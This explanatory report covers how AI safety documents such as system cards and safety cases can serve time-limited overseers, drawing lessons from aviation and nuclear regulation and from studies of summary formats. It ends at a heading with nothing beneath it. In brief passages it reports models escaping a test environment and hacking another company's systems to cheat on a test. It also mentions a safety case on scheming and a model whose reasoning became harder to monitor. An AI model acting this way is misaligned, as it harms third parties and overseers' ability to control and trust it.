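# Designing AI safety documentation that time-limited overseers can use

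## Who has to read AI safety documents, and what is in them?

AI safety documentation is a developer's written record of what an AI model can do, what harm it might cause and what the developer has done to prevent that harm. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish some of these documents when they release a model and send others to governments. Engineers and researchers write most of them, but many of the people who have to act on them are neither.

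An *overseer* is anyone outside the development team who must judge or act on a safety document, such as an official at a regulator or a member of the company's board. Overseers most need to find the *risk-relevant claims*, the statements that would change their decision if they were false. One example is "This model cannot give a novice real help in making a biological weapon." A claim that the model gained four points on a translation test would usually not affect the decision.

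### The documents

The *model card* is the oldest form of AI safety document. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in 2019 as a short document describing a trained model's intended uses, test results and limits. OpenAI's card for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, was one page long. But most people use a model through a product that adds filters and tools, which a card on the model alone leaves out. Developers have therefore moved to the *system card*, a longer release document that covers the model, its safeguards and the product around it. *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* (Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, 2026) traces this change, using OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 as its case study.

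A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Nuclear and railway engineers wrote safety cases long before AI developers did. A safety case has to state its conclusion and show how each result supports it, whereas a card can report results and leave readers to draw their own conclusion. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind outlined a safety case for the claim that a model could not do severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Their evidence was that the model failed tests of stealth and of awareness of its own situation.

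A developer writes a *risk report* at regular intervals to argue how large the risks from all its models are. Anthropic publishes such reports. An *incident report* describes a harmful or nearly harmful event, and the developer either sends it to an authority or publishes it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the models exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test.

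### What the law requires, and who receives it

Until recently, developers released nearly all of this voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act has changed that for *general-purpose* models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the duties. Every provider of such a model must document certain information and give it to the competent authorities or to *downstream providers*, the firms that build products on the model. It must also publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models have further obligations concerning large-scale dangers such as chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

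The Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can now demand documents under Article 91 of the Act, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for the providers of models that pose systemic risk.

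How much a regulator learns still depends a good deal on the provider. Providers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which lists the development steps at which they must disclose information. But providers decide what is relevant at each step and how to describe it, which is Martino Lena's main complaint. Two providers can therefore both comply and still send the Office documents that it cannot easily compare.

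California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish their framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a transparency report with each new frontier model. They must also send summaries of certain risk assessments to the California Office of Emergency Services, which also receives reports of serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. The study credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. One purpose of the law is to produce evidence for later legislation, so legislators are among the intended readers even when the documents aren't sent to them.

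The US federal government relies on developers to cooperate with its testing body, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its agreements with developers as voluntary. CAISSI was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### The readers and their capacity

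Regulators' technical staff have the most demanding task. They decide whether a developer has met its obligations, whether to ask for more and, in Europe, whether to open an investigation. They have expertise and can spend weeks on a document, but there are few of them. The European Commission's *European AI Office* reports more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, later put the total at more than 140 in a parliamentary reply. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* quotes her as saying that over 40 of them work in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

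Journalists' counts from around the start of enforcement are a little lower. Stan put the evaluating unit at 36 people. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) gave 71 for the safety and compliance units together, with about 40 more posts to come in 2027. The difference between 36 and "over 40" is minor compared with the workload. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* counts well over 100 responsibilities for the Office as a whole, and reading developers' documents is only part of some of them. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts now supports the Office in an advisory role.

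The American centre is weaker. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. The Associated Press also reported that the centre had no permanent leader and no longer published its research, although NIST still lists new guidance from it, including a draft now open for comment on how to measure how much AI helps people carry out a task. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

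The British institute has more money but no legal power to demand documents, so it depends on what developers choose to share. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic did not give it access to the model Mythos 5.1 before release. In such a case, outside experts must rely mostly on the developer's own account on the day the model comes out. California's Office of Emergency Services normally handles wildfires, earthquakes and floods, and it is still working out how to sort the AI reports it receives.

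Other overseers have less time, less technical knowledge or both. Board members decide whether management may release a model and whether the company is keeping to its own safety commitments. They usually have a few hours to prepare, with papers that also cover finance and hiring, and few of them could rerun a test. A legislator decides whether the law is adequate and what to ask of the officials who apply it. Virkkunen gave the staffing figures in response to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, who asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules after revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model. An aide with a day to prepare such a question will not read a system card in full.

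Procurement officers decide whether a public body should buy a system and on what terms. They know contracts well but usually know much less about machine learning. CAISSI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of US federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI at the point of purchase. Journalists decide what to tell the public, often on the day of release, and their summary may be the only version a busy legislator sees. Unlike these other readers, auditors get weeks to do their work, under the terms set by a client or a law, and sometimes have access to the underlying evidence. They decide only whether the evidence supports particular claims.

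These readers do not all want the same facts. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) draw on decades of work in corporate sustainability reporting, where information is *material* if omitting or misstating it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of a report's main users. Materiality therefore depends on the decision and the reader's expertise. They observe that a model's benchmark scores may be useful to a researcher or a customer but are "unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers". Investors and policymakers are better served by an account of where the real risks lie and who in the company is responsible for them. Allison-Hope and Wallace conclude that no single report will satisfy everyone. That is probably right about whole reports, but it leaves open whether one document could give each reader a separate entry point.

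### How long the documents are

Khuu and colleagues compiled page counts for OpenAI's cards since 2019 and gave an approximate length for one of Anthropic's. The reading times below are based on 350 words a page and 238 words a minute, a common estimate for adults reading English non-fiction silently.

| Document | Year | Pages | Time to read once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1 | under 2 minutes |
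| GPT-3 | 2020 | 1 | under 2 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 60 | about 1½ hours |
| OpenAI o1 | 2024 | 52 | about 1¼ hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 60 or 64 | about 1½ hours |
| GPT-5.1 | 2025 | 5 | 7 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 27 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2026 | 31 | 46 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | over 200 | about 5 hours or more |

AI safety documents have grown longer since 2019, but not steadily. OpenAI's card for GPT-3 was one page long, and its card for GPT-4 was 60. Several later OpenAI cards are about half as long as GPT-4's, though the one for GPT-5.6 reportedly has 77 pages. One source gives the length of GPT-5's card as 60 pages in one place and 64 in another. The very long documents are Anthropic's, and the one for Claude Fable 5 reportedly has 319 pages. Google's card for Gemini 3 reportedly has 26.

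A 186-page document with 350 words a page contains 65,100 words. At 238 words a minute, reading it takes about 274 minutes, or roughly four and a half hours, which is more than half of a working day for a journalist or a legislator's aide. This estimate is low, because 238 words a minute is a pace for ordinary prose, and a system card is full of tables and unfamiliar terms. It also excludes any time spent checking claims.

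Checking a document takes far longer than reading it. Khuu and colleagues had two annotators, one versed in AI safety and the other in machine learning, list every claim in the GPT-5 card. The two then agreed on a final list with a third expert, from safety-critical engineering, in meetings that took about ten hours over three weeks. If all three attended throughout, the meetings alone took 30 hours of expert time, for a document that one person can read in an hour and a half. The work produced a list of 74 claims and the 22 unstated requirements behind them, but nobody had yet tested whether any of the claims was true. An office with forty technical staff therefore has time to read even 300 pages, but little time to verify them. For a board member or a reporter, even the reading is too much.

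Some claims also rest on choices that a quick reader will mistake for technical facts. Martino Lena points to an example in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra. Astra is trained to refuse dangerous requests, so when it refused a task in a test of dangerous abilities, the testers could not tell whether it was able to do the task. OpenAI counted the refusals as successes, which risks overstating the model's abilities but makes it less likely that testers will miss them. The choice is defensible and OpenAI disclosed it, but the card presents it like a routine detail of method, and an overseer who missed it would misread the scores.

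A shorter card is not necessarily better, because a developer can shorten it by leaving out evidence, and the page count doesn't distinguish that from good editing. GPT-3's single page was quick to read because it contained so little that a regulator could test. The five pages for GPT-5.1 are an addendum to the longer GPT-5 card, so a reader who wants the full evidence has to open both. Several requirements in the GPT-5 card come in turn from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

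A document's length also doesn't show how its evidence is distributed across topics. Khuu and colleagues found 74 claims, 29 of which concerned a single requirement about biological and chemical capabilities. Only one claim supported the requirement that GPT-5 be fair. The card offered a plan for further research on emotional dependency among users rather than a measured result.

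## What do regulators and investigators complain about?

Regulators of aircraft and nuclear reactors were reading long technical submissions decades before AI developers wrote any. Some have recorded in detail what was wrong with those submissions, usually after a crash or a failed application. Their complaints fall into five kinds, and several can apply to the same submission.

| Complaint | What the overseer receives | A clear case |
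|---|---|---|
| Missing content | No account of a danger, or a conclusion without its reasoning | Oklo's application for a reactor licence, 2020 |
| Scattered content | Facts spread over so many documents that nobody sees them together | Boeing 737 MAX certification, 2012–2017 |
| Excess bulk | Minor hazards and major ones at equal length | RAF Nimrod safety case, 2005 |
| Vague wording | A method described too loosely for anyone else to repeat | Oklo's answers to questions, 2020–2021 |
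| Lateness | Information that arrives after the decision it should have informed | Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 |

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft built in the 1960s, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe low in the fuselage, where the crew could not reach the fire and there was no automatic system to put it out. Des Browne, then the defence secretary, announced an independent inquiry in December 2007, according to an extract in *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the inquiry and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

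*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) traces the loss of the Nimrod back over decades. Poor design and later modifications had put fuel close to pipes at 400 degrees. In the 1970s and 1980s, people came to regard fuel leaks as normal. From the late 1990s the RAF flew the ageing aircraft harder and kept postponing its retirement, while the Ministry of Defence was reorganising and cutting its budget. The safety case was the best opportunity to notice the danger before it killed anyone.

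The ministry outsourced the Nimrod's safety case to the aircraft's original manufacturers. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages from the review in the London Review of Books. None of the engineers or aircrew at the Nimrod's base contributed, and very few knew the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session.

The safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft did not properly close off or mitigate 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed Nimrod XV230. It also did not address the lack of fire suppression in a compartment where fuel ran close to great heat. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did not disclose at the 2004 handover how many hazards it had left "Open" and "Unclassified", according to an extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The Ministry of Defence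 accepted the work with little challenge, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. Most people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

An official with ten minutes might have caught the problem if the first page had stated how many hazards were still open. The official would not have needed to understand fuel systems to ask why a finished safety case had left so many risks unresolved.

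Haddon-Cave found the same habits across military safety cases and listed a dozen shortcomings. Contractors wrote at great length, sometimes to justify their invoices and to give the report what he called a "thud factor". They used obscure language and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. They set out to argue that an aircraft was safe when they should have looked for reasons it might not be. Auditors then checked whether contractors had followed the correct process and paid little attention to the quality of the argument.

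Lord Cullen had heard much the same several years earlier, in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. He thought a safety case did not need to set out how every risk was examined. It could point to the methods used and to where a reader could find the details. This is close to a layered document, which opens with what the reader needs to make a decision and puts the evidence later.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", so that authors would start from the risks and stop assuming safety. He proposed six principles for them, with the acronym SHAPED. Read against the faults they were meant to cure, they come to roughly this:

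- **Succinct:** one concise case covers each type of aircraft for its whole life, with a single register of risks behind it.
- **Home-grown:** the organisation that operates the aircraft writes the case itself, and front-line crews and engineers have a major part in it.
- **Accessible:** the people who could use the case can get hold of it.
- **Proportionate:** cost, effort and space depend on the size of the danger.
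- **Easy to understand:** the language is plain.
- **Document-lite:** the authors produce no more paper than the argument needs.

SHAPED rests on an accident inquiry and expert testimony, not on trials with readers, but other safety bodies have found the inquiry's lessons useful. The UK's military aviation regulator, the MAA, devotes a chapter of its safety-case manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, to pitfalls drawn partly from Nimrod. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses British nuclear sites, tells its inspectors in *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) that the lessons match some of its own experience.

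ONR's own list of qualities, however, does not include brevity. ONR wants a safety case to be complete, intelligible, valid, evidential, robust, integrated, balanced and forward-looking. By "balanced" ONR means that authors should identify areas of uncertainty as well as strengths, and explain potential weaknesses openly, for example in the summary or the main conclusions. That is probably a better instruction for an author than "be succinct", because BAE could have cut the Nimrod safety case to ten pages and still left out the number of open hazards.

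### How the FAA lost sight of MCAS

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, DW reported. Investigators suspected the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. They believed it had pushed the planes' noses down in response to a single faulty sensor.

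The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, asked a team of 29 people from nine countries and the European Union to review the certification process. The team's findings, in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), let readers follow the information on MCAS through that process.

Boeing had asked the FAA to certify the MAX as a new version of an older aircraft, the 737 NG. Under the FAA's rules, Boeing had to document only the changes and the parts they affected. Many of its submissions were therefore revisions of documents about the NG, and its description of MCAS was spread across several of them. Boeing showed separately that each change met the relevant regulation, but it never carried out a safety assessment of MCAS as a complete function.

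Boeing originally intended MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres, but during flight tests it extended the system to low speeds, where the aircraft had behaved unacceptably when near a stall. Boeing added this extension in Revision D of the software requirements, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing's safety assessment covered the requirements only up to Revision C, because Boeing considered high-speed flight the critical case. Boeing also did not update its certification plans to describe the low-speed role.

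The FAA also received the hazard analysis too late to influence the design. It arrived at *type inspection authorisation*, the stage at which the FAA clears an aircraft for official flight tests. Even then, Boeing sent only a summary. The details, including important assumptions, stayed in its internal coordination sheets.

The safety of Boeing's design depended on risk-relevant claims about pilots, including that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds of a malfunction. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so it would move about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which a pilot should have been able to overcome, and 2.7 degrees in ten. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault to expect, and the review team found no studies that supported it. A NASA experiment with airline pilots had found substantially longer reaction times.

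A description of MCAS was also dropped from the draft manual for flight crews, so the FAA board that assesses pilot training was not fully aware of the system and could not properly judge what pilots needed to learn.

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but different groups within the agency had received different pieces of information, which made it hard for anyone to recognise what the system could do. The review team believed that technical staff who knew all the details would probably have demanded an *issue paper*, a formal record in which the FAA and a manufacturer settle an unusual question. The team thought this work would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise and lower the nose.

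The team found smaller defects that could mislead a hurried reader just as easily. In one issue paper, Boeing and the FAA used the same two abbreviations with different meanings. The aircraft's certification record listed exceptions to about 40 regulations but none to the rule on cockpit equipment, which implied that the whole aircraft met that rule, although Boeing had applied it only in part. An incomplete list of exceptions can be worse than none, because readers tend to assume full compliance where no exception is listed.

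Members of the team recommended that the FAA reject any description of a function that is split across several documents. A manufacturer could still spread its safety analysis over several documents if it organised them well and clearly recorded the results for each function. An AI developer could apply the same standard to a safeguard such as a filter for dangerous requests. One account should explain what the filter does, what it depends on and what happens when it fails, even if the test results are elsewhere.

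The documents were scattered, and the FAA also had few people to review them. It initially kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own review, then delegated them to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme. The review team never saw the contents of Boeing's briefings to the FAA, so it could not tell how much officials had learned from them. Even a single clear account of MCAS might have gone unread, but two people are far more likely to read one account than to assemble it themselves from revisions of older documents.

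### The application the NRC refused

Unlike the Ministry of Defence and the FAA, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) eventually sent the paperwork back. In March 2020 Oklo, a Californian company, applied for a licence to build a small reactor called Aurora in Idaho. NRC's *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022) describes in detail what followed.

NRC staff immediately found large gaps in Oklo's application. They would normally have delayed a full review until the company filled them, but instead they devised a new two-step procedure. The first step was to take five months and settle four basic questions. Two of these were never resolved. One was how Oklo had determined the *maximum credible accident*, the worst accident it considered realistic. The other was how it had decided which equipment was important enough to safety to need special treatment.

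Oklo asserted that Aurora needed no safety-related equipment to control the nuclear reaction, remove heat or contain radioactive material. At public meetings in August 2020, NRC staff asked how the company had reached its conclusions, and Oklo largely repeated what was already in the application. The NRC followed up with formal questions and audits that autumn. In November it told Oklo that its answers had helped but were still insufficient, and in December Oklo asked for a pause.

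In July 2021 Oklo submitted two reports on its methods. The NRC found that they contained conceptual information "rather than repeatable methodologies", and identified five gaps in one and three in the other. After three more public meetings, Oklo sent revised versions, but the NRC judged that they contained no new substantive information. The NRC denied the application on 6 January 2022, almost 22 months after receiving it.

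The NRC said that it did not have enough information to begin a full review. It did not find the reactor unsafe, and it left Oklo free to apply again. Oklo pointed out to the trade magazine POWER that its application was the first the NRC had accepted for an advanced plant, so everyone had a lot to learn. That is a fair point, since the NRC had created a new procedure for Oklo, which was still developing its own methods.

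Better writing alone might not have rescued Oklo, because an author cannot explain an analysis that nobody has finished. But the NRC's demand for a repeatable method gives overseers a way to tell vague wording from technical difficulty. They can ask whether a competent outsider could follow the description and get the same result. An outsider could not do that if an AI developer wrote only that "expert red-teamers found no serious uplift", meaning that specialists who attacked the model did not get much dangerous help from it. The sentence leaves out how many experts took part, how long they worked, what they tried and what the developer would have counted as serious.

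### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Public complaints about AI documents have often been that they are missing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and described it as its most capable model yet, but did not publish a model card with it. Fortune (2025) considered this a breach of a pledge Google made at the White House in July 2023, when it and other companies promised to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art.

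Google published an eight-page model card 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April, more than a month after the release, it added a 17-page document with the results of specific evaluations. These showed "significant" improvements in areas including hacking, though not yet at a level Google considered dangerous. Google mentioned external testers but did not name them, so readers could not tell whether they included the UK's AI Security Institute.

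In August, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, about the release. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they accused the company of violating the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it had signed at an international summit in 2024. Des Browne, who had announced the Nimrod inquiry as defence secretary, also signed the letter.

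Google said it was meeting its public commitments. The wording of those commitments partly supports this, because companies had promised to report their models' capabilities publicly but had not promised to do so on the day of release. A more basic objection to the letter is that public release is too late a deadline for a model card if most of the danger comes from what a company does with the model internally before then.

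Neither argument helps a reader who has to decide on the day a model is released. A journalist writing about Gemini 2.5 Pro in March had Google's claims about its benchmark scores but no account of its risks. Google's document came 22 days late, too late for that journalist to use, and the fuller results appeared only after the model had been in use for a month.

Unlike Haddon-Cave and the NRC, the legislators who signed the letter had read only public material, had no power to demand more, and did not examine the evidence behind the card. Detailed official criticism usually takes years. Haddon-Cave reported three years after the Nimrod was lost, and the FAA's review team began work two years after the 737 MAX was certified. The European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models only since August 2026.

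### How far the older cases apply to AI

Accident inquiries are weak evidence of how much risk a scattered or bulky document adds, because investigators work backwards from disasters. They find the bad documents behind crashes but do not check whether aircraft that never crashed had equally bad ones. The 737 MAX review team noted that US airlines, under the same certification process, had lost only one passenger in an accident in more than ten years. The inquiries are more convincing about how bad documents contribute to accidents, because they show which fact a particular reader needed and why that reader did not have it.

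A bigger difference is that aviation and nuclear regulators have settled what a submission must contain. ONR leaves the format of a safety case to the operator, but it has a list of what the case must demonstrate. The NRC could tell Oklo exactly which gaps to fill because its rules require complete design information. AI regulators often have no comparable requirements to check a document against. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to decide how detailed companies' safety frameworks should be.

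Martino Lena objects to the same gap in Europe and cites OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway and treated its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. She thinks better testing would not automatically settle whether that was acceptable. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's development where such judgements arise. Developers would have to enter their own decisions on it. The Office could then ask about any blank entry, much as the NRC asked Oklo about its maximum credible accident.

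The older regulators can also withhold permission. Oklo could not build its reactor until it had satisfied the NRC, so every vague answer delayed the company. Neither the AI Office nor California's law requires an AI developer to get approval before releasing a model. The Office can step in later, but the model may already have millions of users while officials are still asking what a paragraph means. Clear documents therefore matter more to an AI overseer than to the NRC, which could wait 22 months because Oklo could not build in the meantime.

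However, the power to refuse did not protect anyone in the Nimrod and 737 MAX cases. The ministry could have rejected BAE's work and the FAA could have withheld its certificate, but the officials did not see what was missing. AI overseers face almost the same problem. The AI Office's forty-odd safety staff deal with several developers at once and are in much the same position as the FAA's 24 engineers.

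One of Haddon-Cave's SHAPED principles, that safety cases should be home-grown, applies poorly to AI. He wanted this because the RAF had left the thinking to a manufacturer that did not fly the aircraft. AI developers are both manufacturer and operator, and they already write their own documents. Their problem is the opposite, because nobody with a different interest in the conclusions has to agree with them.

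The 737 MAX case is especially close to how AI developers document updates. OpenAI's addendum for GPT-5.1 depends on the GPT-5 card, just as Boeing's papers on the MAX depended on those for the NG. Reusing old evidence saves time when a change is small. But MCAS looked like a small change to Boeing, whose engineers did not consider it new because a military tanker already used a version of it. An overseer who receives an addendum therefore needs to know which old tests the developer repeated on the new model, and why the developer believes the other results still hold.

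## Do short summaries help hurried readers or mislead them?

Overseers who cannot read a 300-page system card will read a summary by the developer or a journalist. Some experiments on short documents found that a summary saves time or improves understanding, while others found that readers understood no more with one. In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers wrote the summaries themselves and had no reason to hide anything. Other researchers tested slanted summaries and found that even experienced doctors who read them overrated a treatment.

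### A one-page card against a full report

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to an overseer's task. The researchers, most of them at Nokia Bell Labs, designed a one-page card with the help of 12 people in three focus groups. The top of the card gives an AI system's name, purpose and risk level under the EU's AI Act. The card then lists the system's benefits, its risks with the measures taken against them, and the data and models it uses. Most phrases are under a dozen words, and a QR code links to the full report.

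The researchers recruited 235 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They were 65 software developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public, chosen to match the US population in age, sex and race. Each participant read a card about one AI system and a report about another, and wrote an email of 50 to 250 words after each. Developers and compliance experts advised an ethics committee on whether to adopt the system. Members of the public wrote to the company that had installed it, either to thank the company or to ask it to remove the system.

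Two of the paper's authors scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used. An email scored well if it took a clear position and supported it with varied arguments that were specific to the system.

| Group | Score with report | Score with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
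| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

Every group wrote better emails with the card and finished 17% to 25% sooner. Members of the public who had the card outscored compliance experts who had the report. About four in ten of the developers and compliance experts still preferred the report, and some said it gave them more to work with. One developer found the card so simple that "there may be something missing in the big picture".

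The card in this experiment left out very little, because the researchers wrote the report to cover the same content at greater length. They did not hide a flaw in either document. The experiment therefore didn't test the main worry about summaries, which is that people who read only a card would overlook a danger described on page 140 of a report.

The scoring may also have favoured the card. The two authors who scored the emails looked for context, a recommendation, risks, mitigations and clarity. The card has labelled sections for risks and mitigations, so a participant could do well by following its sections in order. This might partly explain why members of the public beat the experts. Participants were also free to recommend or reject either system, so the scorers had no correct answer to compare the emails with, and a well-argued email can still support a bad decision.

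The systems were also easy to understand. Both were imaginary supermarket tools, one that recognises customers' faces at the checkout and one that reads number plates in the car park. Any shopper can imagine what might go wrong with these, but few shoppers or legislators can picture how a language model might help someone make a biological weapon.

The report cannot have been much like a system card either. Compliance experts read it and wrote their email in less than ten minutes, which is enough time to read about seven pages, so either the report was short or they skimmed it. A summary of a 300-page document would probably save far more time, but it would also have to leave far more out. Bogucka and colleagues do not think cards can replace detailed reports when a company has to back up a claim of legal compliance.

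Bogucka and colleagues also describe a 2023 study in which Vanessa Bracamonte and others showed non-experts a short or a long version of an AI model card. Readers found the long version harder to understand, but the short one slightly lowered their trust in the AI. Lower trust is not obviously a disadvantage for an overseer, though a developer might take it as a reason to write more. Someone who has seen one page of claims probably should trust a system less than someone who has seen the evidence.

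### Summary tables in medicine

Medical researchers have run better tests, because a question about the results of a clinical trial has a right answer. Cochrane, an international network, publishes long reviews of the evidence on medical treatments. In *Summary of Findings tables in Cochrane reviews improved understanding and rapid retrieval*, Rosenbaum, Glenton and Oxman (2010) tested a one-page table placed after a review's abstract. The table lists the most important outcomes, including harms, with the result for each and a grade for the quality of the evidence.

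Their first trial took place at a workshop for newcomers to evidence-based medicine, where 47 people received a review with the table and 25 received it without. With the table, 68% agreed that it was easy to find the results for important outcomes, against 40% without it. But in the discussion afterwards, many people could not work out the risk for treated patients. The table gave only the difference that treatment made, as "9 fewer per 1,000". Rosenbaum, Glenton and colleagues (2010), in *User Testing and Stakeholder Feedback*, report that during the table's development, readers were also confused about what the different numbers referred to.

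The researchers replaced the difference in risk with the risk itself and tried the new table, from a review of whether compression stockings prevent blood clots, on 33 members of Cochrane's own staff. This time they asked factual questions and had participants record how long they took. This was a *find-and-understand test*, which counts how many readers can find a given fact in a document and correctly say what it means.

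With the table, 14 of 15 readers correctly gave the risk of a clot without stockings, compared with 8 of the 18 who had only the ordinary review. For the risk with stockings, the figures were 13 of 15 and 2 of 18. Readers with the table took an average of a minute and a half to find the first number, compared with four minutes for those without it. All these readers worked for the organisation that publishes the reviews, so a board member who has only an unfamiliar system card is unlikely to do better than the group without the table.

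Sharp, Baki and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats*, point out that the table clearly improved the answers to only two of the four questions. Readers with the table also did somewhat better on the other two, which asked how confident the review's authors were and which outcomes were important, but chance could explain those differences.

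The question about the authors' confidence matters most for AI overseers, who need to know how far to trust a result as well as what it is. With the table, 73% of readers said that information on the quality of the evidence was easy to find, compared with 24% without it. But readers with the table took longer to answer the confidence question, an average of 2.1 minutes compared with 1.5, so the table seems to have helped them less than they thought.

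The second trial was also very small. Rosenbaum and colleagues calculated that they needed 58 people in each group but stopped at 33 in total, partly because they lacked time and money and partly because the effect was already so large. Researchers who stop early because an effect is large tend to overestimate it. The difference between 2 of 18 and 13 of 15 is too big to dismiss, though the true benefit may be smaller.

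Sharp and colleagues found five trials of this kind, including Rosenbaum's two, and three showed better understanding. The largest, *Improving GRADE evidence tables part 1* (2016), compared two designs of the summary table among 284 health professionals, guideline developers and researchers. The new design raised the share of correct answers by more than 60 percentage points on two of seven questions, but made little difference on three others. Everyone in that trial had a summary table, so the benefit came entirely from the new table's layout and wording. An AI developer who adds a table to a system card therefore also has to arrange and word it well.

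In 2009, Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch tested a "drug facts box" on consumers. The box lists a drug's benefits and side effects in a standard table. People who saw it instead of the usual small print in an advertisement understood the drug's effects better.

A Kenyan trial that Sharp and colleagues include is less encouraging. Opiyo and others gave the members of a guideline panel their papers a month before a workshop. Each member received an ordinary review on one topic, a review with a summary table on another, and a layered document on a third. They rated the layered document about half a point higher, on a five-point scale, for clarity and accessibility. But neither new format improved their understanding. Correct answers were slightly less common with both, although that could be chance. The panel had a month to read, and people who have studied the whole review may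 not need the summary, so the trial is weaker evidence about an overseer who has one evening.

Buljan and others also found that readers can prefer a document without understanding it better. They gave 99 patient representatives either an infographic or a plain-language summary of a review. The infographic scored 33 out of 50 for reading experience and the text scored 22.5, but both groups had a median of 7 correct answers out of 10. Doctors in a parallel trial also preferred the infographic but learned no more from it.

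Some research on model cards relies on what readers say about them. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan and Drouhard (2022) asked non-expert analysts to compare an ordinary card with one they could explore and test with their own examples. Sixteen said that the visual and interactive elements helped them. This feedback is useful to designers, but it may not show how well readers understood the card. Many people in Rosenbaum's first group got the answer wrong even though the group thought the results were easy to find.

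### What a slanted summary does

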